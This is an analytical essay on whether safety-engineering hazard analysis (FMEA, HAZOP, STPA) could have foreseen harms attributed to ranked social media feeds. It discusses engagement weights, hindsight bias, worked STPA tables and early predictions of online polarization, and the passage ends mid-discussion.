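# Social media recommender systems as a test of how far ahead hazard analysis reaches

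## What is a hazard analysis, and what would count as foreseeing a harm?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees. These systems produce the feeds on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and they determine which news stories, friends' posts and strangers' opinions billions of people see first. Facebook launched its feed in 2006. Researchers, parents and lawmakers have since blamed ranked feeds for worsening adolescents' mental health, making politics more hostile, and ruining the business that used to pay for news, though all three claims are still disputed.

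A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could do harm, done before the system goes into service. Engineers use it in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. Whether a hazard analysis of a social media feed could have caught any of the three effects with the knowledge of the time depends a good deal on what "caught" means. That in turn depends on how the analysis works and how a feed orders its posts.

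### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

The terms here come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for safety engineers. A loss is an outcome that the people affected by a system consider unacceptable. Losses can include deaths, injuries, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of private information. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with some worst-case set of outside conditions, leads to a loss.

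Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power station. A release of radioactive material can kill people in a city only if the city is close and the wind blows toward it. The engineers can do something about the release, but they can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is. The release is therefore the hazard, while the wind and the city belong to the environment. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary, which separates the system from its environment, around the parts over which the designers have some control.

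A release is still a hazard on a day when the wind blows out to sea and nobody is hurt, because a state counts as a hazard if it would lead to harm under worst-case conditions. The definition excludes any state that the system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard, because an aircraft that is prevented from flying cannot do its job.

That exclusion is hard to apply to a feed, because companies built their feeds to produce long visits, many comments and frequent returns. An analyst who lists "people spend hours looking at it" as a hazard has, from the company's point of view, described what the product is meant to do. She would have to specify whose hours, which hours, or what harm results before an engineer could treat it as a condition to prevent through design.

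Losses are easier to include in the analysis. Leveson and Thomas allow a loss to be anything that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, including outcomes that depend on things the designers don't control. A social network could therefore list the closure of a newspaper's newsroom as a loss. But stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis starts, and in practice management, regulators or customers may do the choosing, so a publisher who isn't consulted probably won't have its losses listed. Leveson and Thomas also recommend recording any loss that the analysts decide to leave out, which would help someone reviewing the work years later tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

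Hazard analysis can be done in several ways. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis) as a way to examine how each part of a system could fail, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) as a way to find control actions that are unsafe even when every part works. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, illustrate the difference with a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Most complaints about feeds resemble the spacecraft case more than a broken part, because the ranking does what its engineers set it to do and any harm comes from that.

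How far should the search go? People talk about an analyst's "horizon" as though it were one distance, but it covers at least three.

The most familiar measure of how far ahead a hazard analysis reaches is time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives an example in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised their engagement (the clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time that a platform records) in the short term but lowered it over a year. A test that stopped early would have shown only the increase.

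The analyst separately decides the breadth of the analysis, meaning which people and institutions to include. She can consider only the user, or also the user's family, people without an account, newspapers and political parties.

Harms also differ in how many causal steps separate them from a design decision. Suppose a company changes its feed to rank posts higher when they draw comments. People who run popular pages notice and start writing posts to provoke arguments. Readers then come to think the other side is angrier than it is. Each step is small and fairly believable, but the last is far removed from an engineer changing a setting.

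These distances can easily vary independently. An analysis might cover the next twenty years but only effects on the user, or cover the whole newspaper industry but only as far as next week's clicks. A chain of four steps can also finish within an afternoon.

### How a feed gets its order

Facebook's engineers described their version in January 2021, in a post titled *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*. When a person opens the app, the software gathers everything it could show: posts from friends, groups and pages since the last visit, plus some older ones the person missed. That comes to more than 1,000 posts per person per day on average. A lightweight model cuts the pile to about 500. Heavier models then estimate, for each remaining post and this particular person, the probability of each of several actions, such as a like, a comment or a share. The system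 multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … = Σ weight × predicted probability

The system sorts the posts by score and finally reorders them slightly for variety, so that nobody gets a long run of videos.

Two invented posts illustrate what the weights do. Post A is a photo of a friend's dog, and Post B is a complaint about parking on the friend's street.

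| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with comments weighted 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

With equal weights, the dog post scores well above the parking complaint. With comments weighted at 30, the parking complaint scores nearly twice as much as the dog post. The order flips once the comment weight passes 7.5, where 0.20 + 0.01w equals 0.05 + 0.03w. The reader, the posts and the predictions are the same in each case. Of 100 people like this reader, 97 would see the parking complaint and not comment, but the comment weight still changes their feeds.

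The figure of 30 comes from Facebook's leaked internal documents. As Narayanan pieces them together, they show that in 2018 the company gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like and put comments in the same category. In 2020, having linked viral posts to misinformation, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Twitter used similar weights. When the company published its ranking code in March 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed them in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*: a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75.

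In a second essay, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan explained that Twitter's engineers stored the weights separately from the code because they adjusted them so often. They had already changed the published file once by the time he wrote. If an analyst had inspected the program once and judged it sound, that judgment could have been out of date within weeks.

The basic method is still in use. *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a report that the firm Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence wrote for the British regulator Ofcom, describes much the same sequence for most large platforms, with an early step that filters out posts that break the rules. X, formerly Twitter, published new code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the May 2026 version of its documentation, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions.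 Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so posts likely to provoke them rank lower. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-built feature and now rely on a large neural network to judge relevance, but the system still scores posts with a weighted sum of its predictions.

Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people decide which actions to predict and what value to give each. From here on, "ranking choice" means a decision of this kind. Facebook said in its 2021 post that it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and sets the values accordingly. The sum is still made up of predicted actions, and a survey can only change how much each action counts.

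Narayanan gives a practical reason for this reliance on engagement. A company may care about keeping people happy for years, or about civic life, but nobody has a good way to measure how the placement of a single post affects either. Clicks and comments can be measured immediately, for every post. The formula's time horizon is therefore only moments long, whatever the company intends.

In 2010 Facebook still ranked its feed with EdgeRank, a rule that its engineers wrote by hand, without machine learning. EdgeRank combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age. The following changes matter most for the three disputed effects. All the dates except the first come from Narayanan.

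- 2006: Facebook introduced News Feed, late on the night of September 5, according to Fortune (2016). On September 8 the company announced extra privacy controls in response to what its press release, Facebook (2006), called an "outpouring of feedback".
- 2012: YouTube stopped ranking videos by how likely people were to click and began ranking them by expected watch time. Rewarding clicks had filled the site with misleading and sexualized thumbnails.
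- 2016: Twitter, in February, and Instagram moved from feeds in order of time to ranked ones. Instagram reported that people had been missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds.
- 2016: ByteDance launched TikTok, at first in China under the name Douyin. Its For You feed relies on predicted interest, with little regard to whom a person follows.
- 2018: Facebook rebuilt its ranking around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". The stated aim was to show less from media outlets and brands and more from friends and family.

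The question of what was foreseeable needs a separate answer for each date. An analyst in 2006 would have had very little evidence. By 2018 she would have had twelve years of ranked feeds to study, including the episode in which YouTube rewarded one action, uploaders adapted to it, and the result was bad enough that YouTube changed the reward. "Nobody could have known" might therefore be a fair defence of the first decision on the list but a poor one of the last.

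### Hindsight, and the rules of a fair test

It is hard to judge today whether somebody in 2006 should have foreseen a harm. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this difficulty in three experiments with students in Israel, which he reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read the passage with no ending. Four other groups each read it with an added sentence that stated a different ending as fact, so three of those four groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

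Students who hadn't read an ending gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this sort across four events and several groups of students. In every comparison, the students who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether or not the ending was true.

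Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who weren't given an ending rated this fact 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. This matters when reading old company memos, because a memo that warned of trouble stands out once the trouble has arrived, though at the time it may have been one of many warning of different things.

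In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than people who hadn't been told it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had read no ending, a task close to what a critic or jury does when judging an engineer's decision. They overestimated those students' ratings of the reported ending by 8.7 points. A related study found a similar effect in memory. People who had made predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union later remembered being more confident than they had been about events they believed had happened.

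This tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known is called hindsight bias. A review, *Hindsight Bias* (2012), counted more than 800 scholarly papers that feature it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the original experiments and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial effect of 0.60 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of scores from their mean). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, reports its result in almost the same sentence as Seda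 and colleagues and also looked at depressive symptoms, so the two may well share one set of data, which would leave one success and one failure. It would be rash to rely on the exact figure of 10.8 points, but researchers have found the bias with many other methods.

Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to cure it. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. Intending to be fair to the engineers of 2006 therefore does little to make a test of foresight fair. It is better to admit only knowledge that was available when a company made the ranking choice in question: published research, experience with earlier systems, and dated warnings and internal findings. Former employees' memories of what they thought at the time are much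 weaker evidence because, as the Nixon study showed, hindsight can distort them.

The other rule is that false alarms count against the analyst. Someone who lists 200 ways a feed could do harm, from eyestrain to civil war, will have named almost anything that happens. A colleague who lists eight and gets two right misses more but is far more useful, because a company can act on eight. Hazard analysis permits the longer list because a hazard, by definition, only has to lead to harm in the worst case, and STPA doesn't assign likelihoods. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, mainly to keep the list manageable, but this also makes it harder to be right by listing everything.

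A warning counts as a false alarm only if the company went ahead anyway and the harm didn't follow. If the company heeded the warning and no harm came, the warning may have been right. Because the three effects are in dispute, part of the score has to stay undecided. A writer who said in 2010 that feeds would make teenagers depressed earns credit only to the extent that the evidence shows feeds did so.

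A safety engineer might object that a hazard analysis shouldn't be judged as a forecast. Analysts at a power station don't have to predict the date of a release or the number of deaths, only see that a release is possible and stop it. That's a good objection where the harm is undeniable and the safeguard is affordable. With a social media feed, though, the harm may be small, slow or absent, and the safeguard may mean giving up the engagement that the business depends on. Managers in that position will ask how bad the harm could get and how they would know. Those are fair questions, and an analyst who can answer them should count as having foreseen more than one who can only say that the harm is possible.

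### Five levels of anticipation

It helps, then, to grade foresight. Here are five levels, with an invented warning about sleep to show what each adds.

1. The loss is named. "People may sleep less."
2. A mechanism is named. "The feed has no end, so people in bed keep putting off the moment when they stop."
3. The mechanism is traced to a ranking choice. "We reward viewing time, so the posts that best keep people awake at midnight will rise to the top at midnight."
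4. A direction and a rough size are given. "If we double the weight on viewing time, bedtimes will get later, by something like ten minutes for heavy users and hardly at all for the rest."
5. An observable warning sign is specified. "Compare the people who get the new ranking with those who don't. If the share of visits that run past midnight goes up by more than a twentieth, undo the change."

Someone with no expertise could have reached the first level in 2006, and could have said the same about television. A prediction at the second level is specific enough to dispute. At the third, a designer can act because there is a particular setting to change. *Evaluating recommender systems*, Pattrn's report for Ofcom, makes a similar case for looking at specific design choices. It argues that recommender systems vary so much that there is little value in asking whether they cause harm in general.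 YouTube reached the third level with its thumbnails after the problem had appeared, when it traced the problem to its reward for clicks, which it could then replace.

Most people would fail at the fourth level, and not necessarily through carelessness. Narayanan cites a 2016 study that used a tweet's content and author to predict how many retweets it would get. The best model explained no more than half of the variation, and it did hardly better than a model that ignored the content. Totals over millions of people are steadier than the retweet count of one tweet, so the study doesn't show that the size of a social effect can't be estimated. But it suggests that any estimate an analyst made in advance would have been uncertain.

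The levels needn't come in order, either. Someone who can't predict whether people will go to bed two minutes later or forty can still choose which measure to monitor and how much it may change before the old weights are restored.

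## What would a hazard analysis of a ranked feed have found at launch?

Suppose a social network in 2009 plans to sort its feed by predicted engagement and asks a safety engineer to look for hazards before the launch. The plan is slightly ahead of its time, since Facebook was still ranking posts with a hand-written rule in 2010. The engineer may use only what people knew by 2009.

She could have chosen from several methods. Engineers had used FMEA since the 1940s, according to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024). Chemical engineers had long relied on HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a search for departures from the designer's intent. In 2004 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had published STAMP, a model that attributes accidents to inadequate control over a system, whether or not any part of it breaks.

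STAMP was a theory of why accidents happen. Leveson and others later built the STPA procedure on it, and instructions for applying STPA to social systems came later still. *An STPA Primer* (2013) marks its section on management and social systems "incomplete" in the contents list. Running STPA on a 2009 feed therefore gives the engineer a better tool than she could have had at the time. If she still misses something, it would be hard to blame the real engineers of 2009 for missing it too.

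### Looking for parts that break

An FMEA starts with a list of everything each component has to do. For each item, the engineer writes down how it could go wrong, what the effect would be and what might cause it. She then scores, from 1 to 10, how severe the effect would be, how often the cause is likely to occur and how likely the failure is to go undetected by the existing checks. She multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and the team works on the highest numbers first. Rismani and colleagues describe the last scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures that are easiest to detect, but multiplying the scores would then give easily detected failures higher priority.

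The engineer applies this to the ranker, the software that puts the posts in order. The prediction servers could go down, leaving users with a chronological feed. She scores that 3 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 1 for detection, which multiply to 12. The model could also train on corrupted logs and make poor predictions for weeks, which she scores 5 × 2 × 6 = 60. Both entries are useful, and a competent team could deal with either failure.

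When comments carry a high weight and the complaint about parking overtakes the photo of a friend's dog, the ranker is still doing its job, which is to put the post with the highest score first. No failure has occurred, so nothing in FMEA would have led the analyst to write a row for it. If she had added one anyway for "readers see more quarrels than they would like", she might have rated it 5 for severity, 10 for occurrence because it happens on every visit, and 10 for detection because nobody checks. The resulting score of 500 is more than eight times the score for the corrupted logs, high enough to have alerted her to the problem.

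The analyst would do a little better with HAZOP, which applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to a design and asks what would happen if the system departed from its intended behaviour in each of those ways. "More" would lead her to ask about people spending more time on the feed than intended, but the company intends them to spend as much time as possible, so no amount counts as a departure. At best, her question might get a product manager to name a limit.

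The *STPA Handbook* traces the weakness of these older methods, which examine parts separately, to their assumptions that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and that there are no feedback loops. These assumptions were accurate enough for the electromechanical systems of the past. A feed has a feedback loop because writers change their posts to suit the ranking, and the ranker then trains on how readers respond to the changed posts.

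The handbook has an example of what an analyst can miss this way. Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a university flight simulator, though they didn't break them in the real aircraft. Someone who examined only the pedals or only the pilots would have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots. The cause was that the simulator didn't reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to.

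### STPA with only the company and its users

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides, lists the four steps of STPA: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

To define the purpose of the analysis, the engineer starts by drawing a boundary around the company and its users, which most companies would find natural. She lists the possible losses: users could lose sleep or become unhappier, their private information could reach people they didn't choose, and the company could lose customers. In 2009 privacy would probably have come first, because Facebook had needed to add privacy controls within days of introducing its feed.

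Next she needs hazards. Long visits are the purpose of the product, so she settles on "the feed keeps offering a young user posts that hold her attention past the time she meant to stop". She then restates the hazard as a design constraint, which is that the feed must not do this.

She describes the system's control structure as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process, receives feedback from it, and decides what to do next using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. The product team controls the ranker by setting its weights, and the ranker controls what the user sees by ordering the posts. The ranker receives clicks, comments and viewing times as feedback, and the team receives daily totals.

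Then she looks for unsafe control actions. Thomas's slides provide a table with four columns, one for each way in which an action could cause a hazard. Take the team's decision about how much weight to give viewing time:

- Not providing it: the team sets no lower weight for the accounts of schoolchildren late at night.
- Providing it: the team doubles the weight for everybody, 13-year-olds included.
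- Wrong timing or order: the team launches the new weight after a two-week test in the school holidays, when few of the children had to get up in the morning.
- Wrong duration: the team keeps the weight for years, while more and more users take up reading the feed on a phone in bed.

Most people would think of the doubled weight without any method. The holiday test is less obvious, and the engineer finds it only because the table has a column for timing.

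Finally, the engineer writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act in this way. In one, a 14-year-old girl spends 50 minutes on the feed after midnight. The company records the 50 minutes but not when she meant to stop or how she felt the next morning, so it counts the visit as a success, and the ranker will favour similar posts the next night. The engineer has now traced a mechanism to a ranking choice, which is the third of the five levels of anticipation, but she still does not know how many children lose sleep or how much they lose.

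*Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem* (Tran, 2025) is a real analysis with this boundary. For this master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Tran interviewed 12 female university students in Hue, Vietnam, and then applied STPA to TikTok and its users. The thesis lists three losses: time, the ability to concentrate, and the freedom to grow out of the persona that a student adopts online. It then identifies 17 unsafe control actions, including notifications that stay on the screen until the user responds and time limits that the user can dismiss. In two of the 17, the development team relies on engagement figures to choose its data and its features, and Tran traces the other 15 to these two.

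Tran had trouble defining a hazard. Unlike a plane crash, the damage TikTok does to a student's concentration can't be traced to a particular evening. One solution would be to set a threshold and treat crossing it as the accident. Tran left that to specialists and instead treated each unthinking use of the app as an incident to prevent. This makes the analysis workable, because such incidents are easier to observe than a slow loss of concentration. But it assumes that the incidents add up to harm, which people dispute.

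Tran also found most of STPA's standard categories of cause unhelpful, including inadequate feedback, arguing that they mainly concern malfunctions and that TikTok works as its designers intend. This seems to dismiss inadequate feedback too quickly. No sensor has broken in the case of the 14-year-old, but the ranker has no information about her sleep, which best explains why it keeps recommending videos.

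### Adding the people outside

The *STPA Handbook* describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. People in the region often travel by car ferry, and the ferry's motion triggered the device in rental cars parked on board with their engines off. The disabled cars had to stay on board until enough tow trucks arrived, and the whole ferry system came to a standstill. An analyst who considered only the car, the driver and the thief would have approved the device.

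If the engineer redraws her boundary to include publishers, political parties, advertisers, schools and people without accounts, her control structure becomes much larger.

| Controller | What it decides | Feedback it receives | What the feedback leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Which actions to predict and what weight each gets | Daily totals of engagement; results of tests lasting some weeks | Users' lives months later; effects on anyone outside the network |
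| Ranker | The order of posts for each user | That user's clicks, comments and viewing time | Why she clicked, and whether she was glad afterwards |
| Users | What to read, write and answer | The posts near the top; friends' likes and replies | The posts that ranked too low for them to reach |
| Publishers and parties | What to write and how to present it | Visits, likes and comments for each post | The weights, and when the team will change them |
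| Advertisers | Where to spend their money | Views, clicks and sales | What their money used to pay for elsewhere |

Schools, parents and non-users have no row in the table because they control very little here. They can reach the product team only by writing a letter or calling a journalist.

The table makes the roles look more fixed than they are. Publishers control what material the ranker can rank, but its output determines which publishers prosper. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon met the same difficulty with a medical warning system. If a hospital lets doctors ignore an alert, the doctors are in control, but if it requires them to act on every alert, the software in effect controls them.

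The engineer can now write a complete row for each of the three disputed effects.

| Disputed effect | Loss | Hazard | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Boundary needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents' mental health | A young person sleeps less or becomes unhappier | The feed goes on offering her absorbing posts after the time she meant to stop | The ranker keeps putting the most absorbing posts first, late into the night (applied too long) | The company records viewing time but not sleep or mood, so a bad night looks like a good visit | Narrow |
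| Political polarization | Supporters of different parties come to dislike each other more | Attacks on opponents reach more people than posts that readers value just as much | The team raises the weight on comments although many political comments are angry (provided) | Parties and page owners notice that attacks draw comments and write more of them; the ranker trains on the result | Wide |
| Economics of news | Newspapers dismiss reporters and towns lose coverage | Newspapers depend on the feed for readers, while advertisers can reach the same readers there without paying a newspaper | The team cuts the weight of publishers' posts with no notice (wrong timing) | Publishers have hired staff to serve the feed and lose their visits within weeks; the team's figures show engagement holding up, so it sees no reason to reverse the change | Wide |

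With the narrow boundary, she would have found only the first row in full. She would have found a small part of the second, that some users find quarrels unpleasant. The rest of that row depends on parties and page owners changing what they write, and they aren't in the narrow diagram. She would have missed the news row entirely, because a newspaper is neither the company nor, in any ordinary sense, a user. An engineer using the narrow diagram would see a plan to replace newspapers' posts with friends' posts as an improvement that harmed nobody.

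Even the first row is incomplete in the narrow version, which leaves out losses that don't fall on users as such. A girl without an account may miss out when her classmates make all their plans on the network, and a school may have to deal on Monday with a quarrel that began there on Saturday.

Tran's thesis supports this. Tran discusses the use of social media to manipulate political opinion in the opening pages, but once Tran had drawn the boundary around TikTok and its users, none of the losses involved politics or news.

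The engineer has to include publishers' and parties' responses to the ranking in her diagram, whether or not she counts them as part of the system, because the last two scenarios in the table depend on those responses. The usual advice is to draw the boundary around what the designers can control, which excludes newspapers. She could keep that boundary, which the company prefers, and still add "newspapers close" to her list of losses. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, points out that losses often fall outside the system under study, and that recording them can still lead to new requirements for the system itself. Adding the loss would help, but it wouldn't give her the last two scenarios.

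The table has only three rows because three effects later became famous. A wide analysis in 2009 would have had dozens more, covering risks such as strangers contacting children, employers reading old posts, rumours ruining a local shop, and swindlers posing as friends. The analyst could have defended the news row fairly easily, since newspapers were already losing advertising to the internet. But nothing in STPA would have moved the three disputed effects to the top of her list.

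### Why a mood is harder to control than a car

The engineer could add a row about unhappy teenagers to the analysis without being able to do much about the problem. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) explains why, using four conditions that a controller must meet to control any process. The conditions come from Leveson and from W. Ross Ashby's 1950s book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, so much of this reasoning was available to an engineer in 2009. The paper compares a car's autopilot with "Up-Next", a system that recommends what to read next. It treats the recommender as the controller and the user as the process, with the caveat that this isn't meant to endorse mind control.

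The first condition is a goal, which must include safety constraints as well as an objective. A car's autopilot must reach the destination without breaking traffic laws or hitting other cars. Up-Next has an equally clear objective, a click. A suitable constraint might be that its recommendations must not make the reader more depressed, but there is no agreed definition of a violation, and few laws exist that an engineer could turn into a specification.

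The controller also needs actions that affect the process, as turning the wheel changes where a car goes. A recommended article may change how a reader feels, but so may talking to her mother, failing a test or watching television that day.

The analysis next needs a model of the process. For a car, engineers know what the state consists of, such as position and speed, and can use physics to predict how it will change. For a reader, they don't know whether the state should include only what she wants at the moment or also her mood and long-term aims. They also don't know what form the changes take, so they can't be sure that more data would lead them to the right answer.

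The last condition is observability: the feedback must be good enough to work out the state. In symbols, let *x* be the user's full state and *y* what the company records, with *y* = *h*(*x*). Two people each spend 40 minutes on the feed. One is enjoying herself and the other is miserable and can't stop. If

*h*(enjoying herself) = *h*(miserable) = 40 minutes,

then the company can't tell them apart from that record, however accurately it measures the minutes. A longer record might separate them, for instance if the miserable one eventually deletes her account, but by then the harm has happened.

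Liu and Dean class both cars and recommender systems as partially observable. A car's designers can add another sensor where they need one, but a company that wants to know about its users' moods has to rely on questionnaires, which are far less precise than engineers require.

A recommender can therefore be very good at getting clicks and still be unsafe. The company can check a model that predicts clicks against the clicks it records every day, but the recommender would need a model of something the company doesn't measure to avoid making people depressed. The engineer's most useful warning to her employers in 2009 would probably have been that if the feed made teenagers unhappy, none of the planned measurements would show it. She could have told them this without forecasting anything.

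Liu and Dean use the conditions to classify failures that newspapers had already reported. YouTube Kids relied on viewers to flag disturbing videos, but a small child may not realize that a video is disturbing or know how to report it, so the feedback was inadequate. Facebook's delivery of job and housing advertisements differed by race and sex because the system aimed for likely clicks, a goal at odds with US law. Liu and Dean attribute the failure of Facebook's 2018 change, which favoured posts with long comments, to a faulty process model, because the company didn't foresee that the posts it promoted would provoke anger.

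They also note that long comments may not have been linked to hostility while Facebook was designing the measure, and that the link may have strengthened only once people adapted to it. If so, Facebook's engineers could not have found the problem in their existing data. To foresee it, they would have needed a diagram that included publishers' responses to the weights.

### Trials on machine learning systems

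Several groups have tried these methods on software that learns from data. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of such software for a living. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer also asked participants to talk through how they would apply each method to a system they knew.

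The interviewees liked the structure of both methods but had doubts about using them. Some couldn't see where to draw the boundary. One said you could have a serious concern without knowing whether it was 10 or 90 per cent likely, which is awkward for FMEA because it requires a score. A product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward, because product teams benefit from launching things and risk assessment slows them down. None of the 30 interviewees had expertise in safety engineering, so the interviews are better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of whether the methods work.

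Jatho and colleagues carried out two full analyses, one of them on software that scores American patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Officials wanted fewer overdose deaths, but the developers had built the score to reduce diversion, the illegal distribution or abuse of prescribed drugs. STPA required the team to write down the purpose and the losses first, and they found the mismatch almost at once. Diversion had fallen as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths kept rising. A feed has much the same problem if its owners want users to be glad they came but reward comments. However, Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found the mismatch, so the team may have known where to look.

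Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that learns how much insulin to inject, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They kept the method's four steps but made changes, which they wrote up as a guideline called PHASE. Analysts who follow it count the loss of creativity and privacy as well as death and injury. They also look for a kind of loss scenario rarely covered in the older instructions, in which the software or its uses change faster than the safeguards. A ranked feed is an obvious candidate for this scenario because its engineers keep adjusting the weights.

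In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for much of the hazard analysis of a simple program that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses, then 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, so expense is no longer much of a reason to draw the boundary of an analysis narrowly.

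The researchers explored safeguards for three of their 50 hazards: poor personalization, a missing monitoring dashboard, and no way to withdraw consent. They didn't explore safeguards for the risk that the program might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas, though they had been pleased to discover it and said they wouldn't have anticipated it unaided. The exercise was only a demonstration, but it suggests how a company could have listed the decline of newspapers as a hazard in 2009 and then spent its time on other hazards.

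These trials show what analysts can list, but none of them followed a system for years afterwards to see which items on the list came true.

### Odds, long lists and hindsight

An engineer using STPA in 2009 would have had no probabilities to offer. The *STPA Handbook* defends this by pointing out that calculated failure rates assume failures occur at random, which isn't true of software or people. It gives the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) adds that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

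The battery is a fair warning against false precision, but it doesn't help a manager who has 50 hazards and the money to deal with five. Mylius's argument is strongest for catastrophes, where even a small chance justifies a large expense. A feed that may make some teenagers slightly unhappier isn't clearly a catastrophe, and the company would want at least a rough estimate of the harm before it gave up revenue.

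Mylius also answers the complaint that STPA takes too long and produces too much output. A company can pick the losses it cares about most and pursue only the control actions that could lead to them. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to analyze the reliability of one service. According to Mylius, they found defects, and an earlier analysis would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. Jatho and colleagues recommend describing hazards in no more detail than the analyst needs to control them.

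These measures do shorten the list, but someone has to decide early which losses matter. Google could choose fairly easily because a service failure is obvious and costs the company money. A social network making that choice in 2009 would very likely have kept loss of privacy on the list and dropped harm to newspapers.

The remaining problem is that the analyst knows how things turned out. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several people do the analysis separately and comparing their lists, which would expose one person's blind spots but not hindsight that they all share. A better solution is to use analysts who don't know the outcome. The *STPA Handbook* reports that in some comparisons of methods, the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. However, this claim comes from the method's own developers, and the handbook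 gives no details of the cases. Such a test would be very hard to run for social media, since almost anyone able to do the analysis has already heard what feeds are supposed to have done to teenagers, politics and newspapers. The nearest substitute is to look at what people wrote before they could have known how feeds would turn out.

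## What did outside observers predict, and how often were they right?

In *Electronic Communities* (1997), published nine years before Facebook had a feed, MIT researchers Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson worked out how the internet could drive people apart. They asked whether cheap communication would produce a global village or "cyberbalkans", communities that span the world but have little to do with each other.

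In their model, each person knows about one topic and has time for only a few contacts. As long as distance matters, people make do with whoever lives nearby, so a baker talks to the butcher and the brewer. Once the internet makes distance irrelevant, the baker can spend all her time talking to other bakers. This result depends on the shortage of time, because if everyone had time for everyone else, better connections would only bring people together.

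Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson measure this by listing how much each person ends up knowing about each topic and calculating how far two people's lists overlap, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical proportions. They later published a revised version, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (2005). Its mathematical appendix covers the case where people have *C* contacts each, there are *T* equally common topics, and nobody minds whom they talk to. Two people who start with different topics then have an expected overlap of

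(2*C* + *C*²) / (2*C* + *C*² + *T*).

With two contacts and three topics, that comes to 8/11, or about 0.73. If both people use both contacts on their own kind, the overlap is 0.

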